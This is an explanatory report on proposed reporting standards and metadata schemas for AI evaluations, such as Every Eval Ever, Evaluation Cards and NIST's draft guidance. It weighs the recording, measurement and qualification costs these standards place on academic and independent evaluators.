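# Reporting standards for AI evaluations and what they cost independent and academic evaluators

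## What an evaluation report contains and who bears the cost of writing it

AI evaluation means testing AI models to find out what they can do, how reliably they do it and what harm they might cause. Developers, governments and outside researchers publish the results, usually as scores, and other people rely on those scores to compare, buy or regulate models. A reporting standard for AI evaluations is an agreed list of facts that should accompany a published score, such as the model version, the settings, the scoring method and who ran the test. Researchers and public bodies proposed several such standards in 2025 and 2026. It is unclear whether the standards are worth the work they create, especially for university groups and other small evaluators.

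### One model, two scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the company Hugging Face's public ranking of language models, noticed that Meta's model LLaMA 65B scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Both scores were reported as results on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* recounts how the company's engineers then tested eight models with three different programs that run MMLU. LLaMA 65B got 63.7 percent with one program and 48.8 percent with another. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared record format for evaluations, cites those two scores as a reason to have one.

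All three programs used the same questions and put five solved examples before each one. They differed slightly in wording (one left out the opening line that names the subject) and, more importantly, in how they determined the model's answer. The original code, from the University of California, Berkeley, compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. Stanford's code, HELM, had the model write an answer and checked it against the correct letter. If the model's most likely next word is "Zygote", it gets no point under HELM, but it still gets the point under the Berkeley code if the correct letter is more likely than the other three.

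The leaderboard itself used code from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, which scored each complete answer, letter and text together. For each answer, the code added up the log probabilities of the tokens (word fragments), each given the tokens before it, and picked the answer with the highest total. The wording of the options therefore affected the score, which it did not when only the letters counted.

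| Model | HELM | Berkeley original | EleutherAI, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3 | 58.4 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

The EleutherAI code lowered some scores but raised that of GPT-NeoX 20B, which had been close to the 25 percent expected from blind guessing. It also put Falcon 40B ahead of both LLaMA models. Hugging Face did not decide which method was best. EleutherAI's contributors later changed their code to match the Berkeley version.

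MMLU is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A run is one execution of a benchmark on one model with one set of settings, and a harness is the software that feeds in the tasks and computes the score. A run's metadata is the facts about it other than its score (model version, settings, harness, evaluator, date). Here the benchmark and the model were the same but the harness differed, so readers could have seen from one line of metadata next to each score that they shouldn't compare them. Without that line, as Hugging Face points out, someone who had trained a perfect copy of LLaMA 65B and tested it with the EleutherAI code would have concluded that the training had failed.

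To see which questions caused the gap, a reader needs instance-level data, meaning the model's output and score on each test item. The name of the harness would not have been enough. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) published every raw prompt and prediction from its re-run of MMLU on the major models. It used the same prompts for nearly all of them and listed its scores beside those that developers had reported.

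LLaMA 65B only had to pick an option on MMLU, but many current tests let a model use tools and work through a task over many steps. Evaluators running these tests also have to record the scaffold, the code around a model that lets it act as an agent. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, using the agent benchmark CORE-Bench Hard. One scaffold was cheaper with both versions, but it substantially raised the accuracy of one version and lowered that of the other. A score for "Claude Opus" on that benchmark is therefore about as ambiguous as the MMLU score was if the report doesn't name the scaffold.

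A full report also has to include information that evaluation harnesses don't log. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to state what the test was for, how it worked, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the result is and what conflicts of interest they have. It also asks them to withhold some material, such as test questions about weapons and any large part of a test set, because developers might later train on it and make the scores useless.

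### Who does the testing

First-party evaluation is a developer testing its own models. The developer has access to the model, the logs and the engineers, so it can look up most of the metadata. Third-party evaluation is testing by anyone else, and an independent evaluator is a third party that the developer does not control.

That freedom is a matter of degree. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the leading AI companies largely decide what outsiders may assess, who does it, who pays and what becomes public, and some have set very short deadlines. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of the assessors but argued that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access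 OpenAI's chief executive had pledged two months earlier.

Public institutes have government backing, but in very unequal amounts. Ten of them, from nine countries and the European Union, form a network that runs joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed each member's documented role in three of these tests. In the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the paper found no record of Kenya running a model. An institute in that position can describe its tasks in detail but probably depends on its partners for the run settings.

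METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, is funded mostly by donations, with a small contract from the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free tokens, which in effect give it free use of the companies' models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in credits for one METR investigation, into an attack on Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents. Many assessors are smaller than METR, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their funding brittle and warns that it could make them dependent on the companies they assess.

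University groups, small firms and individuals mostly work with whatever access the public has. That is enough to repeat an entire evaluation of an open model such as LLaMA 65B, but it may not be enough for a closed model, since some companies do not expose the probabilities that the Berkeley version of MMLU needs. Compute also limits these evaluators. Adan and colleagues also looked at twelve African evaluation projects. They rated an evaluation as at most partly independent when the team designed it without controlling the compute, data, funding and model access behind it.

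The public results that Batzner and colleagues collected give an idea of how much these producers differ in scale. Hugging Face accounts for 27,444 runs, the testing firm Artificial Analysis for 8,104 and the Stanford group for 4,712. Another 1,002 come from a project built around the word game Wordle, 238 from a single researcher's lab and five from La Leaderboard. Any standard for published results has to suit both the largest and the smallest producers.

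### Rules on reporting, on testing and on testers

Reporting standards are often discussed together with rules on how to test and rules on who may test, but the three would have had different effects in the LLaMA case. A reporting standard would have allowed all three MMLU scores, provided each was published with the name of its harness. A rule on how to test would have specified one harness. A rule on who may test would have made no difference, since competent teams wrote all three harnesses.

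According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the reporting standard STREAM covers the information companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous, so far for chemical and biological weapons. NAAIMES (2026), the network of public institutes, is one source of guidance on how to test. Its best-practice document is meant for third-party evaluators and aims at shared methods of measurement.

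Rules on who may test are newer and have more legal force. California passed two in September 2026. SB 813 lets an organisation earn state designation as an independent verification organisation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, though Kalkar and colleagues note that it does not require developers to hire one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Illinois had gone further in July 2026 by requiring large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits, starting in 2028, by people who are competent and financially independent of them.

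Some documents cover more than reporting. AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations, requires openness about methods but also sets minimum conditions for the evaluator's access, resources and freedom of analysis. A small group might meet the openness requirement in an afternoon but be unable to meet the others, because the developer grants the access.

### Three kinds of cost

Recording cost is the labour of writing down and formatting what the evaluator already knows. For the MMLU scores, that would have meant noting only a harness name and a version number. The labour grows when each harness keeps its logs in a different format and someone has to convert them. Batzner and colleagues call reformatting existing logs by hand "a large barrier to adoption", and they wrote programs to do it automatically for three common harnesses. They don't report how many hours the manual work takes, so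 their claim is a judgement based on experience rather than a measurement.

Measurement cost is the cost of extra runs, baselines or checks that a standard calls on evaluators to report. For example, when a second language model grades the answers, ISED calls for a statement of how far humans checked the grading. This takes one sentence if the evaluator did check, but otherwise the evaluator must either disclose that or pay people to read a sample of the outputs. Some demands that look like measurement cost almost nothing. ISED calls for nearly every score to carry a confidence interval, the range to expect if someone repeated the test with similar questions. For 83 correct answers out of 100, that range is 74 to 89 percent, which can be calculated from one run with a formula. To find out how much the score varies when the same model answers the same questions again, the evaluator has to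 pay for more runs.

Qualification cost is the cost of showing that the evaluator is competent and independent, through disclosures, written policies or accreditation. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, for example, staff write down the details of any potential conflict, and the organisation asks whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. It is hard to say how much of this is enough. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of twelve evaluation organisations, would bar evaluators that AI companies own or govern, or that have other significant business with them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replies that many of the forum's own members take money from charities whose donors also invest in AI companies, and that staff move between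 the evaluators, the charities and the companies. Bak-Coleman objects to this structure and does not show that the money changed any finding, but another disclosure form would not satisfy a reader who accepts the objection. Kalkar and colleagues would scale the requirements to the verifier's size, so that a small one could offer detailed protocols and conflict declarations in place of a compliance team.

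Evaluators bear all of these costs first, while most of the benefit goes to those who read or reuse the results. For this reason, Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good, which everyone needs but nobody has enough reason to build alone. For verification work, Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay fees into a common fund that would also give grants for shared methods and new entrants, but no similar arrangement pays doctoral students to document benchmark runs.

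### The case for standards and the worry about them

Supporters of standards argue first that readers can compare two scores only if they know the runs were alike in the ways that matter. Replication requires the same facts in more detail, because another team cannot repeat a test if it has to guess the prompts and settings. For poorer groups, the largest benefit may be the ability to reuse results. Running benchmarks is expensive, but researchers who can download well-documented results, ideally with instance-level data, can study how models fail or which questions are too easy without paying to run anything. Officials and buyers also benefit, since they rarely have the means to re-run a test before acting on its results.

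The worry is that documentation takes time away from testing models, especially in small groups, while new models arrive quickly. Much of the work, such as learning a format or writing a program that exports to it, takes about as long for La Leaderboard's five runs as for Hugging Face's 27,444, and a two-person group has nobody to hand it to. A long list of required fields might also discourage people from making new benchmarks, particularly unusual ones that fit the fields badly. ISED favours disclosure but warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. Batzner and colleagues responded to a version of this worry by accepting partial records, even with most fields empty, because a stricter rule would have excluded many existing results.

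These claims need different kinds of evidence. The text of a standard lists the fields to report but not the hours they take. An audit of published results can count how often a field is missing, but a gap matters only if the missing fact would have changed a reader's conclusion. Checking that requires re-running the test with only that detail changed, as Hugging Face did. Estimating hours and money requires asking evaluators, and the easiest to ask are those who managed to publish. The claim about new benchmarks is the hardest to check, because a student who drops a project over the paperwork leaves no record, and the number of new benchmarks can rise for other reasons even while a standard discourages some. Medicine and other fields that adopted reporting rules decades ago allow before-and-after comparisons, but the results may not apply to benchmarks, since a clinical trial takes years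 and has a budget for paperwork, while a benchmark run may take an afternoon.

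## Metadata schemas and documentation forms proposed by researchers

Some researchers have proposed schemas, which are machine-readable definitions of the fields in a record and the values each field may hold. Others have proposed forms that a person fills in for other people to read. Schemas and forms cover much the same facts but differ in who has to supply them, which can matter more to a small group than the number of facts required.

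### What an Every Eval Ever record contains

Every Eval Ever is a schema with a public collection of records. It started in February 2026 as a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a cross-institutional group working on how people report AI evaluations, according to the group's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Batzner and colleagues described it in full in June. Each record is a JSON file (plain text that pairs field names with values) and covers one run on one model. The metadata has five blocks.

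The source block records the organisation behind the result, its relationship to the model's developer, and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard.

The model block identifies the model and records whether the evaluator used it through a company's online service or through software on their own machines. The access method matters because the same model can give different outputs on different services.

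The generation settings include the temperature (how random the choice of each word is), the maximum answer length and the prompt template. For agents, they can also include the available tools and any time limits.

The results block has one entry per metric, which gives the score, its uncertainty if known, the range it can take, and whether higher or lower is better. Readers need the range and direction to interpret the score, since 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a test that counts solved programming problems. If the result is a level such as "low" or "high", the contributor enters an integer and lists what each integer stands for.

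An optional companion file stores instance-level data, with one line per test item containing the prompt, the model's output, the reference answer and the score. The format differs slightly for single questions, conversations and agents that use tools. Each line can include a code computed from the question and its reference answer, so researchers can match the same item across files that number it differently.

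Suppose a university group runs an open model on its own 400-question chemistry exam, using EleutherAI's harness, and the model gets 284 answers right. The record could look like this (all names and values are invented):

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "chem-exam/example-lab_open-7b/1780000000",
  "evaluation_timestamp": "2026-05-28",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1780000000",
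  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example University",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "lm-eval-harness", "version": "0.4.8"},
  "model_info": {
    "name": "Open 7B",
    "id": "example-lab/open-7b",
    "inference_engine": {"name": "vllm", "version": "0.6.0"}
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "Chemistry exam",
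    "source_data": {"dataset_name": "chem-exam", "source_type": "other"},
    "metric_config": {
      "metric_id": "accuracy", "lower_is_better": false,
      "score_type": "continuous", "min_score": 0, "max_score": 1
    },
    "score_details": {
      "score": 0.71,
      "uncertainty": {"standard_error": {"value": 0.023}}
    },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {"temperature": 0, "max_tokens": 512}
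    }
  }]
}
```

Version 0.2.2 of the schema has nine top-level fields, seven of them compulsory. Each result needs a name, a dataset, a description of the metric and a score. A record can omit the date of the run, the software that served the model, the standard error and all the generation settings and still be valid. The "retrieved" time is when the group created the record, in seconds since 1970.

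By the end of the run, the group knows everything in the example or can calculate it from the run, so the only added work is recording it. The schema has places for uncertainty estimates but never requires a second run to produce one.

### Which fields got in, and what happens to the gaps

Batzner and colleagues gathered structured feedback from about 40 researchers and less structured comments from about 110 more. They included a field only if at least one existing framework or published result already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and other evaluators were expected to have the information. Other fields went into a free-form "additional details" entry or were dropped. The last condition should protect small groups, since it counts against fields that only a model's developer could fill in.

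Accepting partial records also lets in scores with little supporting information. Batzner and colleagues give the example of someone submitting another MMLU score for LLaMA 65B without naming the harness. The validator would issue a warning but accept the record, with the harness marked as absent. Anyone comparing harnesses could then filter that record out.

In version 0.2.2 the harness field is compulsory, so a contributor who doesn't know the harness has to write "unknown". *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. Its record of GPT-4o's scores on a Stanford test suite, which a contributor took from the suite's published results, lists "unknown" for both the version of the harness and the service that ran the model.

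Contributors can check a record on their own computer before they upload it. An automatic validator checks it again after upload, and a maintainer then reviews and merges it. The automatic checks cover required fields, data types, permitted values and whether every file the record mentions exists. They also warn if the record looks like a duplicate. They catch a temperature entered as a word, but not a temperature of 0 entered for a run that used 0.7.

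Maintainers never edit an accepted record. If a record has an error, the contributor adds a corrected one, and the old record stays with a pointer to its replacement. If two sound runs give different scores, both stay, and the maintainers do not decide which is right. Records remain valid under the schema version that was current when they were submitted, so a group that contributes once does not have to redo the work after every schema revision.

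### Converters

Batzner and colleagues call their programs for reformatting logs converters. How much work each one saves depends on how the harness keeps its logs.

Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, records nearly everything in one log, including the model, settings, tools, limits and a trace of each item. Its converter also cleans up model names, for example by replacing "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini" with the exact dated version if the log contains it.

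HELM, from Stanford, spreads the same information over several files. The converter needs four of them. A fifth, optional file holds the overall scores, and without it the record may have no overall score.

EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness stores many of the model's settings in a single string, which the converter parses using heuristics. The converter can produce instance-level data only if the evaluator turned on logging of individual answers before the run. When an item has no numeric score, the converter enters a score of 0 and marks the answer as wrong. A missing score therefore looks like a model error in the instance-level file, although the project's own rule is to record missing data as missing.

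Volunteers have added 15 more converters, mostly for public leaderboards. An evaluator who wrote a custom script has no converter and must either type the record by hand or write a small program to generate it. The tools therefore save more work for groups that run standard tests in standard software than for groups that try something new. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that the schema works best for text-based tests of a single model, and that it only partly supports images and audio, human preference votes and systems of several models.

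Another converter, from the EvalEval Coalition, sends scores to Hugging Face, where they appear on the model's page. Hugging Face requires only the dataset, the task and the score. The converter fills these in from an existing record and links back to it, so readers can still find the evaluation settings. It handles four benchmarks so far. Before submitting anything, it checks for scores already on the page, flags conflicts and waits for the contributor to confirm.

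This gives independent evaluators a much larger audience for little extra work. Anyone can submit a score for any model, but the model's author can reject the submission or hide the result on that page. The Every Eval Ever record stays public either way.

### Evaluation Cards and the display of gaps

Evaluation Cards, also from the EvalEval Coalition, is a website that combines Every Eval Ever records with descriptions of the benchmarks and basic facts about the models. Reuel and colleagues based its contents on a review of the literature. From 748 candidate papers they kept 52, extracted 730 recommendations and sorted them into five stages of an evaluation's life:

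- **Design** covers the goal, the ability under test, the writing of test items and research ethics.
- **Before execution** covers the protocol, the scoring method, baselines and precautions against contamination (test questions turning up in a model's training data).
- **Execution** covers logs, the analysis and any changes made during the run.
- **Lifecycle** covers access to the data and its later upkeep.
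- **Reporting and publication** covers what the evaluator makes public and whether others can replicate it.

Many of these recommendations concern decisions and results that evaluators usually don't publish, such as what a pilot run showed. Reuel and colleagues left those out of the website because they thought asking evaluators for them would bring back the barriers that had hindered earlier forms. The remaining list has 28 fields.

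The website also replaces the usual trio of model, benchmark and score with a path of up to five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For example, GPT-5 has a published score of 0.994 "on MATH". The website's path for this score lists the MATH family, the composite index of the firm Artificial Analysis, the benchmark MATH-500, the split "advanced-math" and the metric accuracy. Readers can then see whether another "MATH" score comes from a different subset.

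To place a score on its path, software has to recognise that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" are the same model, and it has to match benchmark and metric names in the same way. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names of each kind by hand, taken from the collection they had used to develop the matching rules. The software was right for 98.3 percent of models, 86.7 percent of metrics and 77.4 percent of benchmarks. An error can merge two benchmarks or split one in two, which distorts comparisons between evaluators.

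Four signals accompany the scores:

- **Reproducibility** flags a result if the settings needed to repeat it are missing. The basic version requires the temperature and the maximum output length, plus the plan and limits of the run for agents. It leaves out random seeds and hardware.
- **Reporting completeness** is the share of the 28 fields that have an entry.
- **Provenance** shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and lists known risks of the benchmark.
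- **Comparability** flags scores for the same model and metric that differ by more than a 5 percent threshold, and lists the settings that differ.

The comparability threshold is the same for every benchmark and does not account for random variation. On a test with 30 questions, a difference of two answers is enough to trigger a flag, so a flag on such a short test is weak evidence about the quality of either run.

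Officials and other non-specialists see a plain-language version of these signals, while researchers can switch to the list of missing settings.

The website shows when a field is empty. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* calls for leaving missing scores unestimated and treating "every absent field as a claim not made". Reuel and colleagues likewise give no letter grades, pass marks or completeness rankings. Small evaluators therefore face no formal penalty for gaps, but completeness is still scored between 0 and 1, and the coalition advises benchmark makers to fill in their metadata to raise the score. Some readers will surely treat it as a grade. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high score as proof of a good evaluation, when it only measures documentation.

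### Benchmark descriptions drafted by a language model

A harness's log records how a run went, but usually not the benchmark's purpose or limitations. BenchmarkCards, a template by Anna Sokol and colleagues, covers what a benchmark measures, how to interpret its results and what its limits are. Auto-BenchmarkCards fills in the template automatically. It collects text from a software catalogue of benchmarks, from Hugging Face and from the benchmark's own paper, uses a language model to write the card, and then checks the card for factual consistency. It also adds likely risks from a catalogue compiled at IBM.

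Of the 118 benchmarks in the collection with GPT-5 results, the 64 that had a drafted card scored 93 percent on completeness, and the rest scored 11 percent. How well a benchmark is documented on the website therefore depends mostly on whether the software had produced a card for it, not on anything its makers did recently.

Reuel and colleagues describe the factual check but give no error rate for the cards, so it is hard to say how far to trust the drafts. They point out that the check tests for accuracy but not coverage, so a card passes if its statements are true, even when it leaves out a more important limitation.

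Information on a card can also be accurate but not apply to the score it accompanies. In one worked example, the card for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, accompanies a score of 0.8434 on GPQA Diamond. The card opens by describing 448 questions, but Diamond is a subset of 198, and the score corresponds to answering 167 of those correctly. Someone who calculated the score's uncertainty using 448 questions would get too narrow a range.

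### Forms that people fill in

EvalCards has almost the same name as Evaluation Cards but is a separate proposal. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short summary for developers to publish with each model. It covers the following:

- the kinds of input and output tested, such as text or images
- the languages tested
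- results on abilities, with the benchmark, metric and prompting method for each
- results on safety, in the same format
- risk assessments by third parties, with the evaluator's name and a link
- footnotes

The card has one row per benchmark, so its length depends on how many the developer ran. Dhar and colleagues want it to be easy to write and do not require tests that need a lot of computing power. The developer fills in the card, so independent evaluators appear in it mainly as the subject of an entry.

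Dhar and colleagues tried the format on three models, using public documents and entering "N.A." where they found nothing. Even for OLMo 2, an open model with unusually good documentation, they often had to look up a benchmark's paper or website to find out which metric the developer had used, which they found time-consuming. A developer would have known the answer at once, which suggests that reconstructing a record afterwards takes far more work than writing one at the time. Dhar and colleagues did not count the hours, however, and they list reporting effort as something future studies should measure.

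The trial also exposed a weakness in the form, which has one column for scores obtained without solved examples in the prompt and another for "alternative prompting". For many Qwen3 and Gemini Flash 2.0 scores, the documents did not make clear which applied, and Dhar and colleagues put them under alternative prompting. Someone who read only the card would think those tests had used alternative prompting. "N.A." is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the developer never ran the test or that the test's details are missing. The Evaluation Cards rule of leaving unknown cells empty avoids putting scores in the wrong column, but an empty cell is as ambiguous as "N.A."

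*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Meta, proposes a form that documents an evaluation rather than any model's results. It has 27 questions in five sections: who made the evaluation and why, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable it is. The evaluation's makers fill it in once, using a template or web form, and everyone who later reports a score can refer to it. Some questions are compulsory, mainly those needed to reproduce the test. The others are recommended, so that people can adjust the detail to the time they have.

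Most of the 27 questions only require evaluators to record information, but the section on reliability can also require them to take measurements. Its topics include whether experts reviewed the test items, how scores vary when the prompt changes and how well an automatic judge agrees with humans.

The three sample factsheets that Bordes and colleagues filled in are uneven. The one for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, appears to leave the size of the test blank, although it mentions 164 problems under limitations. The one for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, lists a small set of 80 questions but describes the design as dynamic with periodic updates. These slips are small, but the people who designed the form made them, which suggests that hand-filled forms need checking as much as machine-drafted ones do.

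### Registering the plan before the run

Pre-registering a study means publishing its plan, including how the researchers will score and analyse the results, before running it. This makes it harder for an evaluator to try five prompts and report only the one that gave the most striking score. María Victoria Carro and colleagues have drafted PREP-Eval, a protocol for AI evaluations that combines a pre-registered plan with a report afterwards.

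Writing a plan before the evaluation is the most demanding of the proposals, even if the plan is short, because it can't be done retrospectively, whereas a converter can extract details such as temperature from old logs. The evaluator also has to settle the design early, which suits a test of a specific claim better than exploratory work, such as looking for tasks on which a new model fails. Writing a plan probably also delays groups that want to publish within days of a model's release.

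Reuel and colleagues chose not to collect such plans themselves. Their schema has a field for a link to a plan, but it was empty throughout the collection. They intend to connect to PREP-Eval once it is running.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it documents | Number of fields | How it gets filled in | If a field is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | One run of one model | 9 at the top level (7 compulsory), plus 7 per result (4 compulsory) | By converter, or by hand | Optional fields can be missing; compulsory ones may contain "unknown" |
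| Evaluation Cards | A published score with its benchmark and model | 28 | By machine, from other sources | The website shows the gap, without a grade |
| Auto-BenchmarkCards | One benchmark | Supplies up to 26 of the 28 Evaluation Cards fields, as for the benchmark MMLU-Pro | By a language model, from published text | Completeness falls on Evaluation Cards |
| EvalCards | One model's results on many benchmarks | Six sections, with a row per benchmark | By hand, by the developer | "N.A." |
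| Eval Factsheets | One benchmark or other evaluation method | 27 questions | By hand, by the evaluation's makers | Allowed for recommended questions only |
| PREP-Eval | The plan for an evaluation, then a report on it | A plan and a report, not a fixed record | By hand, starting before the run | Nobody can add the plan after the run |

The proposals mostly document different things, so an evaluator might need to complete several of them. A university group that releases a benchmark and tests ten models on it could need to complete one factsheet and ten Every Eval Ever records, all naming the benchmark, its makers and its metric. If the group also wanted to pre-register, it would write much of this again.

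### The dispute over forms

Reuel and colleagues cite this duplication as an argument against forms in general. They argue that manual checklists are mentally taxing, repeat work already done for model documentation, and leave results scattered where nobody can compare them. They add that such documentation has had little uptake. They would rather extract what is already public and show what is missing.

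The opposing worry is that voluntary fields will stay empty. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories and leaderboards may keep omitting important settings, and in their own collection the service that ran the model is missing or unknown for 98 percent of results. Bordes and colleagues address this by making the reproducibility questions compulsory. One commenter on the Every Eval Ever schema also wanted a compulsory field for whether the evaluator ran the model locally or through a company's service, with a link to the model's files if they are public.

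Extraction is better for settings that a harness already logs, because it saves labour and avoids the typing errors that come with copying a temperature by hand. It cannot supply facts that only the evaluator knows, so the evaluator has to write those down. The 11 percent completeness of benchmarks without a drafted card suggests how little a collection of scores contains on its own. Auto-BenchmarkCards can fill in much of the missing information for a well-known benchmark with a paper and a public dataset, but a student's new benchmark may have neither, so someone has to write the description. The EvalEval Coalition in effect accepts this, since its website invites benchmark makers to supply goals, scoring rules, intended uses and limitations.

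Requiring more fields might not help, because people can easily enter "unknown", and it could exclude older results. As a compromise, the schema could require more fields for new runs than for scores copied from old papers. Its source block already distinguishes the two, so this would not need another field.

The disagreement is milder than it sounds. Ruchira Dhar, first author of *EvalCards*, also co-wrote *Evaluation Cards*, and *EvalCards* suggests that software could draft its form for a person to check.

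### Where contributors found the schema unclear

A schema is also easier to fill in when people understand its fields. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* compiles comments on version 0.2.2 of Every Eval Ever from a shared document and notes from a July 2026 discussion. It counts 79 open comments and no resolved ones. There are fewer problems than comments, since many comments are replies to one another. Most of the commenters were already involved in the project, so anything that confused them would probably confuse a newcomer too.

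The metric identifier drew the most comments (nine), followed by the run identifier and the source block (six each). Several people disliked the name "source metadata", and one had seen it confuse a contributor. The name is unclear partly because "data" can refer to either the test questions or the reported results. The run identifier includes the record's creation time, so submitting the same result twice produces two identifiers and possibly a duplicate.

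The harness field causes trouble for the groups that have no converter. Evaluators without a standard harness had entered many different values. One commenter suggested that they all write "custom", while another preferred "unknown". "Unknown" would be wrong for a university group with its own script, because the group knows what it ran, and a later reader could not tell its record from one whose harness nobody recorded.

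The most consequential confusion concerns the field for the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer. One commenter asked why it ignored the evaluator's relationship to the makers of the dataset, and another asked what to enter when one company made the model, the benchmark and the evaluation. The project also hasn't settled how to treat LLM Stats, a website that gathers scores from many places. If LLM Stats republished a score that a developer had reported, the contributor could enter either the developer's relationship or that of LLM Stats. A proposed fix would record the relationship of whoever produced the score. Until the project settles this, some developers' own scores may look independent, and the error would carry over to Evaluation Cards, which relies on the same field for its provenance signal.

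Commenters also found that the schema has no way to mark a score as an average. In one set of records, "Mean win rate" looks just like the individual benchmarks it summarises, and one commenter's software has to rely on guesswork to tell them apart.

Some of the remedies proposed in the July notes are simple: clearer explanations of the fields, a worked example of the "unknown" entry, and the same instructions on all three sites where the project publishes them. Until the project makes these changes, anyone who fills in a record by hand also has to work out what several of the fields mean.

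## Official guidance and rules, and whom they bind

The schemas and forms that researchers have proposed are voluntary, and so is nearly all the guidance that public bodies have written on testing AI models and reporting the results. The binding rules mostly apply to developers of large models. They affect independent evaluators indirectly, for example by requiring that any evaluators a developer hires have certain qualifications.

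### NIST's draft on benchmark tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. It covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models, in which software scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its main readers as technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI. The guidance is voluntary. The comment period closed on March 31, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

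The last of the draft's three parts is about analysing and reporting results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through its practices one by one:

- **Statistical analysis (3.1):** evaluators work out how uncertain the score is.
- **Sharing details and data (3.2):** evaluators consider publishing results for each test item as well as averages. Releasing transcripts, the full record of what the model did, is an "emerging" practice.
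- **Qualified claims (3.3):** evaluators limit their conclusions to what the test supports.

Most of the work in reporting item-level results and transcripts is recording them. A group that uses a standard harness already has the files, but it has to check them for anything it shouldn't publish.

The draft distinguishes two sources of uncertainty, the choice of questions and the variation in a model's answers to the same question. The cost of the statistics depends on which one the evaluator wants to reduce.

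Take the university group's chemistry exam again, with 284 right answers out of 400. Suppose the model always gets 240 of the questions right, never gets 72 of them right, and has an even chance on the other 88. If the group asks each of n questions K times, the standard error of the score is:

SE = √[(B + W/K) / n]

B measures how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question (0.151 here), and W measures how much its answers to the same question vary between attempts (0.055 on average). One run gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points and five runs give 2.0, so the group would pay for five times as many answers to reduce the error by about a tenth. Adding 400 questions of the same kind would reduce the error of a single run to 1.6 points with only twice as many answers, but somebody would have to write the questions.

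Repeated runs are more useful for identifying consistent failures. After one run, the group has 116 wrong answers and cannot tell which of them the model would get right on a second try. For this reason, Princeton University researchers, who ran each task five times in their own study of AI agents, want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. Under the draft, evaluators weigh the number of attempts against cost, so a small group can run its test once and report the uncertainty.

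NIST also suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. It asked commenters which practices matter most, in general or for particular audiences. Ranking the practices would help small groups decide what to do first when they can't do everything.

### Templates for models and datasets

Another NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026), looks more like the forms that researchers have designed. It provides templates for describing models and datasets to the public. It defines datasets to include data for evaluating a model, so the dataset template would also suit the questions in a benchmark.

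The basic templates have seven broad fields for a dataset and eight for a model, and in each the only compulsory field identifies the document's subject. A longer default version breaks these fields into many smaller ones and makes a few more compulsory, such as a short description of the model. Third-party evaluation is optional even in this version, so a developer could conform fully and leave out every independent test of its model. Confidence intervals appear only as an example of what another optional entry might contain.

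The requirements can grow later, because anyone may write a "profile" that adapts the templates to a domain such as medicine. A profile can make optional fields in the basic template compulsory, but not the reverse.

The templates could save work for groups that test many models on one benchmark. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend linking to a dataset's existing documentation and adding only what differs. The chemistry group could therefore describe its exam once and link to that description from each model's record. This would avoid some of the repetition that Reuel and colleagues dislike in forms.

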